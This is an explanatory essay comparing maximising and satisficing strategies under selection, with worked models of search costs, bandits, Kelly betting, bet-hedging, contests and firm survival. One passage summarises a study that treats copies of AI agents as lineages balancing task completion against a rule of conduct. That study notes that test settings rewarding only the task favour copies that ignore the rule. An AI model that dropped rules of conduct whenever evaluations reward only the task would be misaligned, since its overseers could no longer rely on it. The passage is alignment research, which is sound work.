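# Whether maximising or satisficing strategies do better under evolutionary and cultural selection

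## What maximising, satisficing and selection mean

A maximiser is an agent that always takes the available option that ranks best by its own goal. A satisficer takes an option that meets a threshold, called its aspiration level, and then stops looking. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm, a charity or a whole movement. Philosophers and economists have long argued about which policy is more rational, which is a separate question from which one spreads. Selection is the change in a population's mix of strategies that results when people imitate neighbours who prosper, parents pass values to their children, investors back the firms that made money last year, and organisms, companies and congregations that cannot support themselves disappear.

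A maximiser gets as much as it can of whatever it wants, which may have little to do with what helps it reproduce or be copied.

### Simon's definition of satisficing

The idea of satisficing goes back to 1955, when Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, tried to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory with a chooser of limited knowledge and computing power. Economic man knows his alternatives, can rank all their outcomes, and picks the best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. His chooser instead scores each outcome as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, 1 or 0, examines alternatives one at a time, and takes the first that scores 1. This can require far less computation. When Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, each with roughly 10^24 possible continuations over the next sixteen moves (eight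 a side), he needed to examine fewer than 100.

Simon's 1955 paper did not name the procedure. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace the word to a 1956 sequel, in which Simon showed how an organism with very limited mental powers can survive by using a satisficing rule that suits its surroundings. They reduce the basic model to three steps: set an aspiration level; search until an alternative meets or exceeds it; if none does within a fixed period, change the level and keep searching.

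The philosopher David Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, illustrates the difference between satisficing and maximising with a diner who walks along a cafeteria line looking for a balanced and reasonably tasty meal. A satisficer takes the first adequate meal. A maximiser (Schmidtz writes "optimizer") continues to the end of the line, or until time runs out, and then takes the best meal, which may be the same one the satisficer chose.

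In Simon's account, a satisficer's threshold rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A satisficer whose standard rises after every success does not stay content. Modellers of organisations often use "hill-climbing" algorithms, which accept a change only if it improves on the present state. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) describes this rule as an aspiration level of any improvement greater than zero. A simple hill-climber therefore accepts the first small gain it finds, and repeats this until no nearby change helps. Whether it counts as a satisficer depends on whether one considers a single step or the whole climb.

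### Three things called maximising

Simon expected the objection that satisficing ignores differences between acceptable options. If a seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price for a house, offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that offers often arrive one by one, so the seller must take or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether a better offer will come. He added that extra money may matter less and less to the seller, in which case a yes-or-no score is a fair approximation. So a satisficing rule can reflect either how an agent has to search or a limit to what the agent wants.

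Schmidtz distinguishes maximising from satisficing. As a way of searching, maximising is a rule for when to stop. A sophisticated maximiser stops once the chance of finding something better, multiplied by what it would be worth, no longer justifies the resources needed to keep looking. A satisficer stops because what he has found is good enough, without making that calculation. Even if they stop at the same point, they do so for different reasons and need different information.

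Schmidtz also contrasts moderate with immoderate aims, a distinction separate from that between satisficing and maximising. Someone who wants to be a millionaire by the age of thirty can still be a satisficer with a very high aspiration level, and someone of modest needs can compare every option in order to meet them as well as possible. For questions about selection, a sharper distinction between satiable and insatiable values is useful. A limited amount of resources can fully satisfy a satiable value, such as having a dry place to sleep. The would-be millionaire's goal is also satiable, though large. With an insatiable value, such as the number of souls saved or the size of a fortune, more resources are always better.

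An agent can also satisfice in small things in order to maximise in large ones. In Schmidtz's example, a person who wants life as a whole to go as well as possible takes the first decent brand of toothpaste, because the time is more useful elsewhere. Similarly, a single-value movement, meaning a group that devotes nearly all its effort and resources to one value, may settle for adequate offices and letterhead.

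Economists often use "maximising" in another sense, to mean behaviour that looks optimal from outside. Artinger and colleagues quote Milton Friedman's 1953 defence of this usage, which holds that assumptions, however unrealistic, should be judged by whether the theory predicts accurately enough for the purpose in hand. On that view, it does not matter whether anyone actually calculates the optimum.

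Simon's example of a house seller shows how little such behaviour reveals about the agent. In an appendix, he worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the odds of every future offer. On any given day, it equals the price the seller can expect by refusing that day's offer and choosing well afterwards. Suppose a seller has three days and receives one offer a day, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On the last day the seller must accept whatever is offered, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything below $15,000. Half of the second day's offers will exceed that price, averaging $17,500, and the other half leave the seller with the last day's expected $15,000. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect $16,250, so that is the lowest offer to accept on the first day. A seller who knows nothing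 of probability, but starts with a high price and lowers it as the days pass, may behave in nearly the same way, and an observer who saw only the refused and accepted offers could hardly tell the two apart.

This outside view can fit any behaviour if it is applied loosely enough. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, cites the economist Sidney Winter, who conceded in 1964 that any behaviour can be rationalised as maximising. Callebaut finds the same problem in biology. Optimal foraging theory treats animals as making the best use of their feeding time and energy. More results contradict its numerical predictions than support them, but modellers can often restore the fit by adding another factor or two. Evidence that a creature behaves optimally is therefore weak evidence that it pursues a maximising goal.

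Real agents can have any one of these features without the others:

- A tenant who inspects every flat in town before signing a lease searches like a maximiser, but wants only one flat.
- A collector who would always like more stamps, and who buys the first decent album on each market day, has an insatiable value and searches like a satisficer.
- A plant that turns its leaves towards the sun may catch almost as much light as its shape allows, though it compares no options and has no view about how much light is enough.
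- A speculator who wants boundless wealth and studies every share on the exchange may still go bankrupt through a false belief about prices. Nobody watching would call the result optimal.

There is a best option only if the agent can compare the options, and Simon pointed out that people often cannot, as when one job has the better salary and another the better climate. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging. An agent with a single value has some advantage because ranking everything on one scale makes its choices simpler, but that scale is not necessarily the right one for survival.

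### What selection needs

Simon distinguished how an organism should choose, given its limits, from how its choices would look to someone with a more complete model of the situation. He touched on survival only in passing, remarking in a footnote that one might also judge a choice mechanism by its survival value. Such a judgement bears on which strategies become common only if three conditions hold.

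Selection requires variation in strategies. If every firm in an industry sets prices by the same rule, the rule's share stays at 100% even when some of the firms fail. Selection also requires transmission, so that a successful agent's strategy reappears in its children, pupils, imitators or branch offices. Finally, some strategies must lead to more success than others. If strict and easygoing parents raise equally many children who resemble them, strictness will become more or less common only by chance.

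A strategy's fitness is the rate at which it leaves copies of itself, whether by birth, teaching, imitation or investment. The familiar claim that markets eliminate firms that do not maximise profit assumes all three conditions, and also that profit determines which firms grow.

Values can spread through vertical transmission, from parents to children, or horizontal transmission, between people who are not parent and child, as when a colleague wins someone over to a cause or a start-up copies a rival's methods. Under vertical transmission, a group's growth depends on both births and retention, the share of its children who stay in it as adults. Suppose that couples in one group raise six children and half of them stay, while couples in another raise four and all of them stay. The first group replaces every two parents with three adult members and grows by half in a generation, while the second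 doubles. Strict religious groups with large families grow or decline according to this product of family size and retention.

Horizontal transmission can run much faster than vertical transmission, because it doesn't have to wait for children to grow up, and it can counteract differences in birth rates. A celibate order has no vertical transmission at all and lasts as long as it keeps recruiting. A value that takes up so much effort that its holders have few children may still spread if those holders are persuasive. Conversely, a group can have larger families than all its rivals and still lose its young people to the surrounding culture.

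### How fast an advantage works

Even a small, steady advantage in fitness will carry a type to dominance in the end, but the end may be far off. Take a type that starts at 1% of a population and grows 1% faster per generation than everyone else. The ratio of its numbers to the rest starts at 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.01. The type reaches half the population when the ratio reaches 1, so the number of generations n satisfies

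1.01^n = 99, or n = ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 4.595 / 0.00995 ≈ 462.

With an advantage of 10%, the divisor is ln 1.1, about 0.0953, and n falls to about 48. If a human generation is 25 years, the smaller advantage takes about 11,500 years and the larger one about 1,200. If a "generation" is instead one yearly round of investment or recruitment, they take 462 and 48 years.

For most of the wait, an observer could easily miss the change. With the 1% advantage, the type makes up about 2.7% of the population after 100 generations and about 9% after 231, halfway through the wait. The calculation also assumes that the advantage stays constant for centuries and that nobody switches type. If one member in a hundred switched to the majority type each generation, the 1% advantage would vanish, since 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1. Arguments that some type of agent must eventually dominate because it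 grows a little faster depend heavily on those two assumptions.

### What counts as doing better

"Doing better" can mean a higher chance of survival, faster growth or a larger final share. These often go together but can differ. Suppose three groups each begin with 100 members and run for 50 rounds. In each round, every group has its own growth rate and its own risk of sudden collapse.

| Group | Growth per round | Risk of collapse per round | Chance of lasting 50 rounds | Members after 50 rounds, if it lasts | Share, if all three last |
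|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2% | none | 100% | 269 | 14% |
| Fast | 20%, up to a ceiling of 500 members | 1% | 61% | 500 | 26% |
| Broad | 5%, no ceiling | 0.5% | 78% | 1,147 | 60% |

The cautious group is the safest. The fast group grows quickest and fills its niche by the ninth round, when the broad group has only about 155 members. The broad group overtakes it around round 33 and, unless it collapses, ends with the largest share. A researcher who stopped counting at round 20 would conclude that the fast group does best, while one who looked only at which groups survived to the end would choose the cautious group. So a finding that satisficers go bankrupt less often is compatible with a finding that maximisers have the largest fortunes.

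### Why a maximiser can lose

In a hypothetical valley, two types of household have equal land and skill. The painters spend every hour they do not need for bare survival on painting, because they always prefer more paintings. They raise just enough children to replace themselves. The other households also like paintings, but one is enough for them. Once they have it, they spend their remaining time on crops and children, and they raise eleven children to adulthood for every ten that the painters raise. Children grow up to live as their parents did. If the other households begin as 1% of the valley, they make up half of it after about 48 generations and 99% after about 96. The painters still achieve what they set out to do, since in every generation each of them paints more than any of these neighbours, but painting more does not give them more descendants.

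Contentment helped these households only because having enough of one thing freed time to raise children, which selection in this valley rewards. Had they slept through their spare hours, they would have raised no more children than the painters, and the shares of the two types would not have changed. A household that maximised the number of its surviving children would overtake both types. The result can also reverse if the trait spreads by teaching as well as from parent to child. If a large output of paintings attracted apprentices who took up the master's devotion, and did so faster than the other households raised extra children, the painters would gain.

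The painters' goal also matters. They count only the canvases they paint themselves. A painter who cared about how many paintings were made in the valley over the next thousand years would have reason to raise children first and paint later, and would be much harder to displace.

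## Models of single agents facing search costs and chance

In the simplest models, a single agent, or a lineage of agents sharing a policy, has no rivals and faces a choice with a cost or risk. The payoff determines how fast the policy spreads.

### The price of looking further

Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each costs 0.02 to inspect. The searcher may stop whenever it likes. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. Simon's house seller faced one with a deadline and no fee. Without a deadline, a searcher who refuses an offer is back where it started, so the best policy is a single threshold r that never changes. To find r, imagine holding an offer worth exactly r and paying for one more draw. The draw helps only if it exceeds r, and its average gain is

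∫ (x − r) dx from r to 1 = (1 − r)²/2.

At the best threshold, this gain equals the fee, so (1 − r)²/2 = 0.02, which gives 1 − r = 0.2 and r = 0.8.

A searcher with threshold a accepts an offer worth (1 + a)/2 on average, after an average of 1/(1 − a) draws, so its net payoff averages (1 + a)/2 − 0.02/(1 − a). A searcher that inspects a fixed number n of offers and keeps the best averages n/(n + 1), minus 0.02n in fees.

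| Policy | Average offer taken | Average fees | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Stop at 0.5 or better | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Stop at 0.8 or better | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Stop at 0.95 or better | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| Inspect six, take the best | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Inspect ten, take the best | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The searcher that inspects ten offers ends up with a slightly better one than the searcher that stops at 0.8, but incurs twice the search cost. The best fixed number of offers to inspect is six, which nets only 0.74. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 does as well as the searcher that inspects ten. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.98 does much worse, because it needs fifty draws on average and its search costs slightly exceed the value of the offer it accepts.

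If offspring were proportional to net payoff and the fee stayed constant, the type with a threshold of 0.8 would grow about 13% faster per generation than a population that inspected ten, and would go from 1% of the total to half in under 40 generations. The best threshold is r = 1 − √(2c), where c is the fee, so a fee of 0.08 lowers it to 0.6. A lineage that kept its inherited threshold of 0.8 would then net 0.5, while one that used the new best threshold would net 0.6.

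### A maximiser under another name?

The searcher with a threshold of 0.8 takes the first offer that is good enough, as a satisficer would, but no other policy earns more on average. Schmidtz would distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser using this threshold by their reasons for stopping, but selection acts on the payoff, which is the same for both. If thresholds vary across a population and children inherit them, the average will drift towards 0.8 even if no one calculates that value. If the search fee changes, an agent that calculates its threshold can adjust at once, while one that inherited its threshold cannot.

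The calculation also assumes the searcher knows the range of offers. To study agents that have to learn how rewarding their options are, researchers use the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a row of slot machines. Each machine pays out with its own fixed probability, which the agent does not know, and each pull used to test a poor machine could have gone to a better one. Researchers usually measure the agent's performance by its regret, the expected reward it gives up by not playing the best machine every time.

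Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analysed a satisficing rule for this problem. The agent scores each machine by taking its average reward minus the aspiration level and multiplying the result by the number of times the machine has been tried. It then plays the machine with the highest score. Suppose one machine has averaged a reward of 0.4 over seven pulls and another 0.6 over two. With an aspiration level of 0.7, both fall short and score −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent tries the less familiar machine. With an aspiration level of 0.3, both are acceptable and score 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent stays with the familiar machine even though the other has paid better on average.

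If at least one machine's payoff exceeds the aspiration level, this agent eventually settles on such a machine. If the level lies between the payoffs of the best and second-best machines, only the best one qualifies, so satisficing and maximising lead to the same choice. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi argue that total regret then stays below a fixed ceiling however long the agent plays. They concede that their derivation relies on approximations, and they support it with simulations. By contrast, the regret of an agent with no advance knowledge of the payoffs must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pulls. The satisficer's advantage comes from starting with a number that separates the two best machines, which must come from some source, perhaps evolution or experience.

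Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, reached a similar view by a different method. They defined eight goals that combine a reward threshold with a required level of confidence, and showed that these are equivalent to standard maximising problems. For the four goals that concern the reward on each pull rather than the long-run average, the proof assumes that rewards follow a bell curve. The goals still differ in how many pulls they require. An agent that will accept any machine within a margin ε of the best, and wants to be right with probability 1 − δ, needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² pulls. Halving the margin quadruples that number, and no finite number of pulls makes the agent certain.

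An aspiration level can also be out of reach. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) ran the same satisficing rule 1,000 times on eight machines with random payout probabilities. They set the aspiration level at 1, which only a machine that always paid could meet. The agent never settled, and its regret grew linearly. A version that lowered its aspiration level in response to results lost much less. An agent that never settles differs from a competent maximiser, which soon stops playing machines it knows to be bad. Shinriki and colleagues treat maximising as the special case of satisficing in which only the best option meets the aspiration level.

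A satisficer with exactly the right threshold therefore does as well as a maximiser under selection. Their performance differs when the threshold is wrong, and which one does better then depends on the size and direction of the error. In the search example, any threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 beats every fixed sample size, so a satisficer has considerable room for error.

### Gains that multiply

Search fees are subtracted from a payoff, but many gains and losses compound. Invested money earns a return on the whole sum, and a population grows in proportion to its size. Suppose an agent can choose each round between a gamble that multiplies wealth by 2 or by 0.4 with equal chance and a safe asset that multiplies it by 1.05. The gamble's mean factor is 1.2, so an agent that maximises expected wealth will stake everything on it every round.

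After T rounds, wealth equals the starting sum times the product of the factors X₁, X₂, …, X_T. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

(1/T) ln(W_T / W₀) = (1/T)(ln X₁ + ln X₂ + … + ln X_T).

By the law of large numbers, the right-hand side settles down to the average of ln X as the rounds go by. This average is the long-run growth rate. For the gamble it is

½ ln 2 + ½ ln 0.4 ≈ 0.347 − 0.458 ≈ −0.112,

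a typical factor of e^(−0.112), or 0.894, per round. The safe asset's rate is ln 1.05, about 0.049. One doubling and one bad round together multiply wealth by 0.8, so a gambler with average luck gets steadily poorer.

Over 100 rounds the gamble multiplies wealth by 83 million on average, because a tiny number of gamblers make enormous fortunes, but the median gambler ends with about 1/70,000 of their starting wealth. The safe asset multiplies wealth by about 130. Only about 3% of gamblers finish ahead of it, and after 1,000 rounds fewer than one in a billion would. An agent that maximises expected wealth is right to gamble by its own standard, since the gamble has the highest mean. But if growth in wealth determines which policies survive, almost every copy of that agent will disappear.

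An agent can instead stake a share f of its wealth on the gamble each round and keep the rest in the safe asset. Its wealth then grows by a factor of 1.05 + 0.95f in a good round and 1.05 − 0.65f in a bad one. The average logarithm of this factor is highest when f is about 0.255, which gives a typical factor of 1.069 per round and multiplies wealth nearly 800-fold over 100 rounds. Choosing the stake that maximises the average logarithm of wealth is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. A Kelly bettor is as much a maximiser as the ruined gambler, but it maximises the quantity that determines long-run growth.

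### Shared and separate risk

The same factors can also describe numbers of descendants. Each member of a lineage leaves two offspring on average if things go well and 0.4 if they go badly. If one event, such as the weather, determines the outcome for every member, the whole lineage doubles or shrinks together, and its typical growth factor is 0.894, as before. If each member faces the same odds independently, about half of a large lineage does well and half does badly in every generation. The lineage then grows by a factor very close to 1.2 and outgrows one that takes the sure 1.05.

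Separate luck keeps the lineage from dying out because the lucky members leave more offspring, who each draw afresh. It doesn't help a hundred investors who each toss their own coin and never pool their money. Each investor's fortune still tends to be multiplied by 0.894 with each toss, and nearly all of them end up poor.

In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, Brennan and Lo (2012) built a general model of this contrast. Each individual chooses once in its life between actions a and b, which yield random numbers of offspring x_a and x_b. A type is defined by its probability f of choosing a, which its children inherit. When all individuals share the same draw, the type's long-run growth rate is the average of ln(f·x_a + (1 − f)·x_b). If the average of x_a/x_b and the average of x_b/x_a both exceed 1, the fastest-growing type mixes the two actions. The gamble and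 the safe option above satisfy this condition, with averages of 1.14 and 1.575. In the best mixture, about a quarter of the lineage takes the gamble, which is the Kelly stake as before, with members in place of money. When each individual has its own draw, the type that always picks the action with the higher mean grows fastest.

In Brennan and Lo's example, animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In the 75% of generations that are sunny, a nest in the valley produces three young and a nest on the plateau produces none. In the rest, rain floods the valley and the results are reversed. An animal that always nests in the valley can expect 2.25 young, and one that nests there 75% of the time can expect 1.875. Brennan and Lo simulated five types, each starting with 10 members.

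| Chance of choosing the valley | Members, generation 13 | Generation 14 | Generation 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87 | 42 | 0 |
| 50% | 462 | 768 | 61,131 |
| 75% | 31,149 | 69,954 | 173,996,290 |
| 90% | 435 | 1,155 | 7,203,495 |
| 100% | 15,943,230 | 0 | 0 |

After 13 generations, the type that always chose the valley outnumbered the type that chose it 75% of the time by about 500 to one. Rain then wiped it out. Its extinction within 25 generations was nearly certain, because the chance of 25 sunny generations in a row is below 0.1%.

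The winning type matched its choices to the odds, a pattern that psychologists call probability matching and usually count as an error. It is not satisficing either, since the animals have no aspiration level and do not search. Biologists call similar behaviour bet-hedging. Exact matching depends on the example's assumption that a wrong choice leaves no offspring. If a nest in the wrong place produced half an offspring on average, the best share of valley choices would rise to 85%. If it produced one, always choosing the valley would be best. Brennan and Lo also leave out mutation, sexual reproduction and any effect of one animal's choice on another's success.

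Fourteen years later, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, applied the model to lineages of AI agents: the many running copies of one system, of which people keep and duplicate those that earn approval. Each copy has two objectives, to complete its task and to observe a rule of conduct, and in each generation the environment rewards only one of them. Every copy that served the rewarded objective leaves m copies, and the others leave none. If the environment rewards the task with probability p and a share f of the lineage pursues it, the growth rate is

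ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which is highest when p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), that is, when f = p. With p at 0.8, the fastest-growing lineage sends 80% of its copies to the task and 20% to the rule. A copy in that lineage earns a reward only 68% of the time, against 80% for a copy that always does the task. Yet a lineage of copies that all do the task survives for five generations on average.

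Departing from the best division lowers a lineage's long-run growth rate. A lineage that sent 90% of its copies to the task would lose about 0.044 from its growth rate, and after 100 generations it would typically be about 1% as large as one that sent 80%.

Brennan and colleagues show that an agent that weighs two objectives, but always takes the action with the higher total score, still dies out if the environment sometimes rewards the other action in the same situation, because all its copies do the same thing at the same time. The same applies to any maximiser in the sense used so far, whether its goal is narrow or broad, if its copies rank the options identically and a shared event can make the top-ranked one fatal. If the outcome is common to all copies in half the generations and separate in the rest, the best share for the task rises from 80% to 88%. If it is never common, the best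 share is 100%, so pursuing only the task wins.

A lineage's growth depends as much on its environment as on its policy. In a test setting that rewards only task completion, the single-minded lineage grows fastest, and its weakness is not visible. Brennan and colleagues also show that a population can find the right division without any individual learning. If it starts with many lineages, each with a fixed division, those whose division suits the latest outcome grow, and the population's average shifts much as a statistician's estimate shifts with new data. With a suitable spread of starting types, the average and the estimate match exactly.

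### Needing enough to survive

Some payoffs matter only if they reach a certain level. An animal that needs 10 units of food to survive the night might have to choose between a certain 9 units and an even chance of 14 or 2. The gamble's mean is 8, so an animal that maximises expected food takes the 9 and dies, whereas gambling would give it a 50% chance of survival. If it needed only 9 units, the certain option would guarantee survival and the gamble would reduce its chance to 50%. Whether it should gamble therefore depends on whether the safe option is enough, a pattern that also appears in studies of foraging animals. Firms face a comparable threshold in bankruptcy.

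Simon's yes-or-no score describes this situation exactly. A satisficer whose aspiration level equals the survival requirement takes the sure meal when it is enough and gambles when it isn't. An agent that maximises its probability of survival makes the same choices. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 9 starves if survival requires 10, as does the maximiser of food.

An agent's requirement may be to do better than somebody else rather than to reach a fixed quantity. In *Conditionally Risky Behavior vs Expected Value Maximization in Evolutionary Games*, Roos and Nau simulated agents that chose twice in each generation between a safe 4 and an even chance of 8 or nothing. Both options have a mean of 4, so an agent that cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either. Six strategies started with 1,000 agents each. When offspring were proportional to payoff, all six strategies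 kept their shares. Under tournament selection, each agent met a randomly drawn opponent and the one with the higher payoff reproduced. The strategy that gambled first, then played safe after a win and gambled again after a loss, took over more than two-thirds of the population.

That strategy earns 12 half the time, 8 a quarter of the time and nothing a quarter of the time, so it finishes above the average of 8 twice as often as below it. In a tournament, finishing with nothing is no worse than losing narrowly. The strategy behaves much like a satisficer that takes risks until it is ahead and then protects its gain.

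The result is less robust than it looks. The conditional gambler wins 62.5% of the time against an agent that always plays safe and collects 8, but 12.5 percentage points of that come from ties at 8 that a coin toss settles. If the risky prize were 7.8 instead of 8, those ties would become losses and each agent would win half the time. Two simpler strategies, which take one safe and one risky option in a fixed order, also survive in the simulation because the conditional gambler wins only half the time against them.

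### Contests with a single winner

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that whether winner-take-all contests favour risk-takers depends on how many compete and how they meet. Second place in such a contest is worth no more than last, which seems to favour taking risks. Examples include patent races, which reward the first firm to finish, and competition for mates in species where a few males father most of the young.

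In the main model, an infinite population splits at random into groups of m players. Each player inherits a preference for one lottery and draws a result from it. The player with the highest result in the group has m offspring, who inherit its preference, and the rest have none. A preference for a lottery spreads if the players who have it win more than their proportional share of contests, whatever the mixture of players in the group.

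In groups of two, the riskier lottery may lose. If one player always scores 1, a rival who takes a long shot, scoring 2.5 with probability one-third and 0.25 otherwise, has the same average and much more risk but loses two contests out of three. A rival who takes a more moderate gamble, scoring 1.5 with probability two-thirds and 0 otherwise, also averages 1 but wins two out of three. Success in a pair depends on how often a player scores higher, which risk can raise or lower. Dekel and Scotchmer point out that these three lotteries form a cycle, in which the moderate gamble beats the sure score, the sure score beats the long shot, and the long shot beats the moderate gamble in five contests out of nine.

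The long shot does better in larger groups. If one long-shot player competes against nine who always score 1, it wins whenever it scores 2.5. This happens one time in three, although its proportional share is one in ten. With these numbers, the long shot wins more than its share against the sure thing in every mixed group of five or more. In general, a lottery spreads in large groups if it has the better upper tail, meaning that its chance of reaching any score above some level is never smaller than its rival's, and is greater for some of those scores. Dekel and Scotchmer call this tail dominance. The losers' scores don't matter because in a large group somebody almost always does extremely well.

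Dekel and Scotchmer found a weaker effect when the whole population competes for one prize. In their second model, a single winner produces the entire next generation, and rare mutations reintroduce the losing type. Suppose one type scores 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the other scores 0 or 2. The first has the higher average score, and it takes over when many small groups compete. In one huge contest, the winner will almost certainly have scored 2, which both types do equally often, so luck decides the winner and the population spends about half its time as each type. But if one type can reach scores that its rival can't, a large population with rare enough mutations will consist of that type almost all the time.

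Risk-taking in these models differs from maximising. An agent that wants as much as possible of some good, and values each unit equally, is indifferent between a certain payoff of 1 and a gamble with an average payoff of 1. In a large contest, that indifference would lose it the prize. A satisficer with an aspiration level so high that only the gamble could meet it would take the gamble, as winning the contest requires.

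### Ten thousand simulated environments

*Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* (Wu and Pulcu, 2026, *Royal Society Open Science*) appears to make a broader case for risk-taking. In its simulation, 1,000 randomly generated strategies competed in each of 10,000 environments. Each environment had 100 pairs of gambles, one per generation, and each gamble offered a 5% to 95% chance of winning 10 to 100 points. The strategies differed in how steeply they valued larger prizes, how they distorted probabilities, and how consistently they chose the option they valued more. Most of the winners were risk-seeking, in the sense that they valued a prize twice as large more than twice as much.

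The term is misleading here, because a strategy's success depended only on the expected value of its choices. A volatile choice and a steady one with the same mean earned the same, so risk itself neither helped nor hurt a strategy. Wu and Pulcu attribute the winners' success to picking the option with the higher expected value more reliably.

The most successful strategy was, in effect, a more accurate maximiser of expected value. It raised the size of the prize to the power 1.88 and, very nearly, its probability to the power 1.86. Multiplying the two gives roughly the expected value to the power 1.87, which ranks options in almost the same order as expected value does but widens the differences between them. Choice in the model is noisy, and the noise matters less when the options seem further apart. For example, a 60% chance of 50 points is worth 30 on average, and a 70% chance of 40 points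 is worth 28. A chooser that values both correctly, with the moderate level of consistency that Wu and Pulcu use for comparison, picks the better option about 83% of the time. The winning strategy picks it almost every time.

Earlier runs with only 15 strategies fit this reading. The risk-seeking strategy with undistorted probabilities came to dominate when choices were very noisy, but the strategy that valued both prizes and probabilities correctly took over when choices were more consistent. In the larger competition, too, the winner's advantage over a strategy that valued both correctly shrank as that strategy's choices became more consistent.

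Two further features of the model limit what one can infer from it. It multiplies a group's payoff per head by its size to get its fitness, so a large group gains on a small one even if their members choose equally well. This helps explain why the correct valuers could not recover when Wu and Pulcu started them with fewer members. Wu and Pulcu also suggest that fiercer competition increases risk-seeking, but the trend across their eight population sizes was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). The strategies also do not compete for scarce resources or face a shared disaster. If one bad draw could have wiped out every holder of a strategy, as rain did in the valley, choosing the higher mean more reliably might have been a handicap.

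## Models of firms competing for capital and survival

The market selection argument holds that markets eliminate firms that do not maximise profit. Its two main sources differ on how well a firm must do to survive.

### Alchian and Friedman

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that a manager facing uncertainty cannot maximise profit. Any action may lead to a range of profits, and the ranges for different actions overlap. If one plan has a higher average and another a narrower spread, neither is "the maximum". But selection can still act on the profits firms actually make. Firms behave differently, whether by design or by accident. Those that make profits carry on, those that make losses run out of money, and other firms copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common.

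In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, though none of them knew about the petrol. Similarly, if wages rise and no employer changes the size of its workforce, firms that happen to employ fewer workers per machine will have lower costs and a better chance of survival. The average firm will then use less labour, as textbook theory predicts.

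In Alchian's model, a firm needs only positive profits to survive. Suppose the best possible bakery in a town would earn $100,000 a year, and of the three actual bakeries, one earns $20,000, one earns $5,000 and one loses $10,000. Only the third has to close, though even the most profitable earns far less than the maximum. Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

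Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that a business whose behaviour happens to agree with informed maximisation will prosper and gain the means to expand, while any other will lose resources unless outsiders keep supplying them. He took this as support for treating firms as if they maximised. His conclusion is stronger than Alchian's, and his argument adds the premises that firms closer to the maximum grow faster and that competition is strong enough to remove firms that are merely adequate.

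### Winter's objections

Sidney Winter, who developed an evolutionary theory of the firm with Richard Nelson, questioned how success would be passed on. A firm that did well by accident may do something else next year, and its rivals cannot copy a policy it never knowingly had. Alchian discussed imitation, including conventional price mark-ups, but expected copiers to make mistakes. Winter added that weak competition puts little pressure on firms that fall short.

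Nelson and Winter also argued in 1982 that the ranking of policies by profit may change with market conditions, which change as some firms grow and others shrink. A policy that wins while it is rare may therefore not be the best once it is common. However, in a simple model with fixed prices and one technology open to all, they found that profit maximisers' retained earnings grow fastest and these firms take over.

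*A Tale of Two Classics* makes a related criticism from evolutionary biology. It likens Friedman's defence to "naive adaptationism", the habit of assuming that selection has perfected a trait without testing other explanations for why it persists.

### Why a profit-maximising firm fails

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled firms with uncertain earnings. Earnings add to a firm's capital, losses and payouts to the owners reduce it, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero. They define profit as the expected total of all payouts, with later ones discounted at the market rate of interest. They count payouts instead of earnings because a manager who maximised the present value of earnings would never pay anything out, and investors would get no return.

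Suppose a firm's yearly earnings average $1 million and typically fall about $2 million above or below that (a variance of 4, in millions). It starts with $4 million, and the interest rate is 5%. Each dollar it keeps makes failure less likely but delays a payment to the owners. Dutta and Radner assume decreasing returns, meaning that an extra dollar of capital adds less to average yearly earnings than the interest on a dollar. In the simplest version, used here, it adds nothing and serves only as insurance, which is worth less as the firm gets richer. At some level of capital, b\*, keeping one more dollar raises the value of the firm by exactly one dollar. The firm therefore pays nothing while its capital is below b\* and pays out everything above it.

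To find b\*, let V(y) be the value of all future payouts when the firm has capital y. Below b\*, V satisfies

(s/2)V″ + mV′ − rV = 0,

where m is average earnings, s their variance and r the interest rate. A failed firm pays nothing, so V(0) = 0, and at b\* the slope V′ is 1 and V″ is 0. The solution is

b\* = 2 ln(λ/θ)/(θ + λ),

where θ and −λ are the two values of x that solve (s/2)x² + mx − r = 0. In the example, θ is about 0.0458 and λ about 0.5458, so b\* is about $8.4 million.

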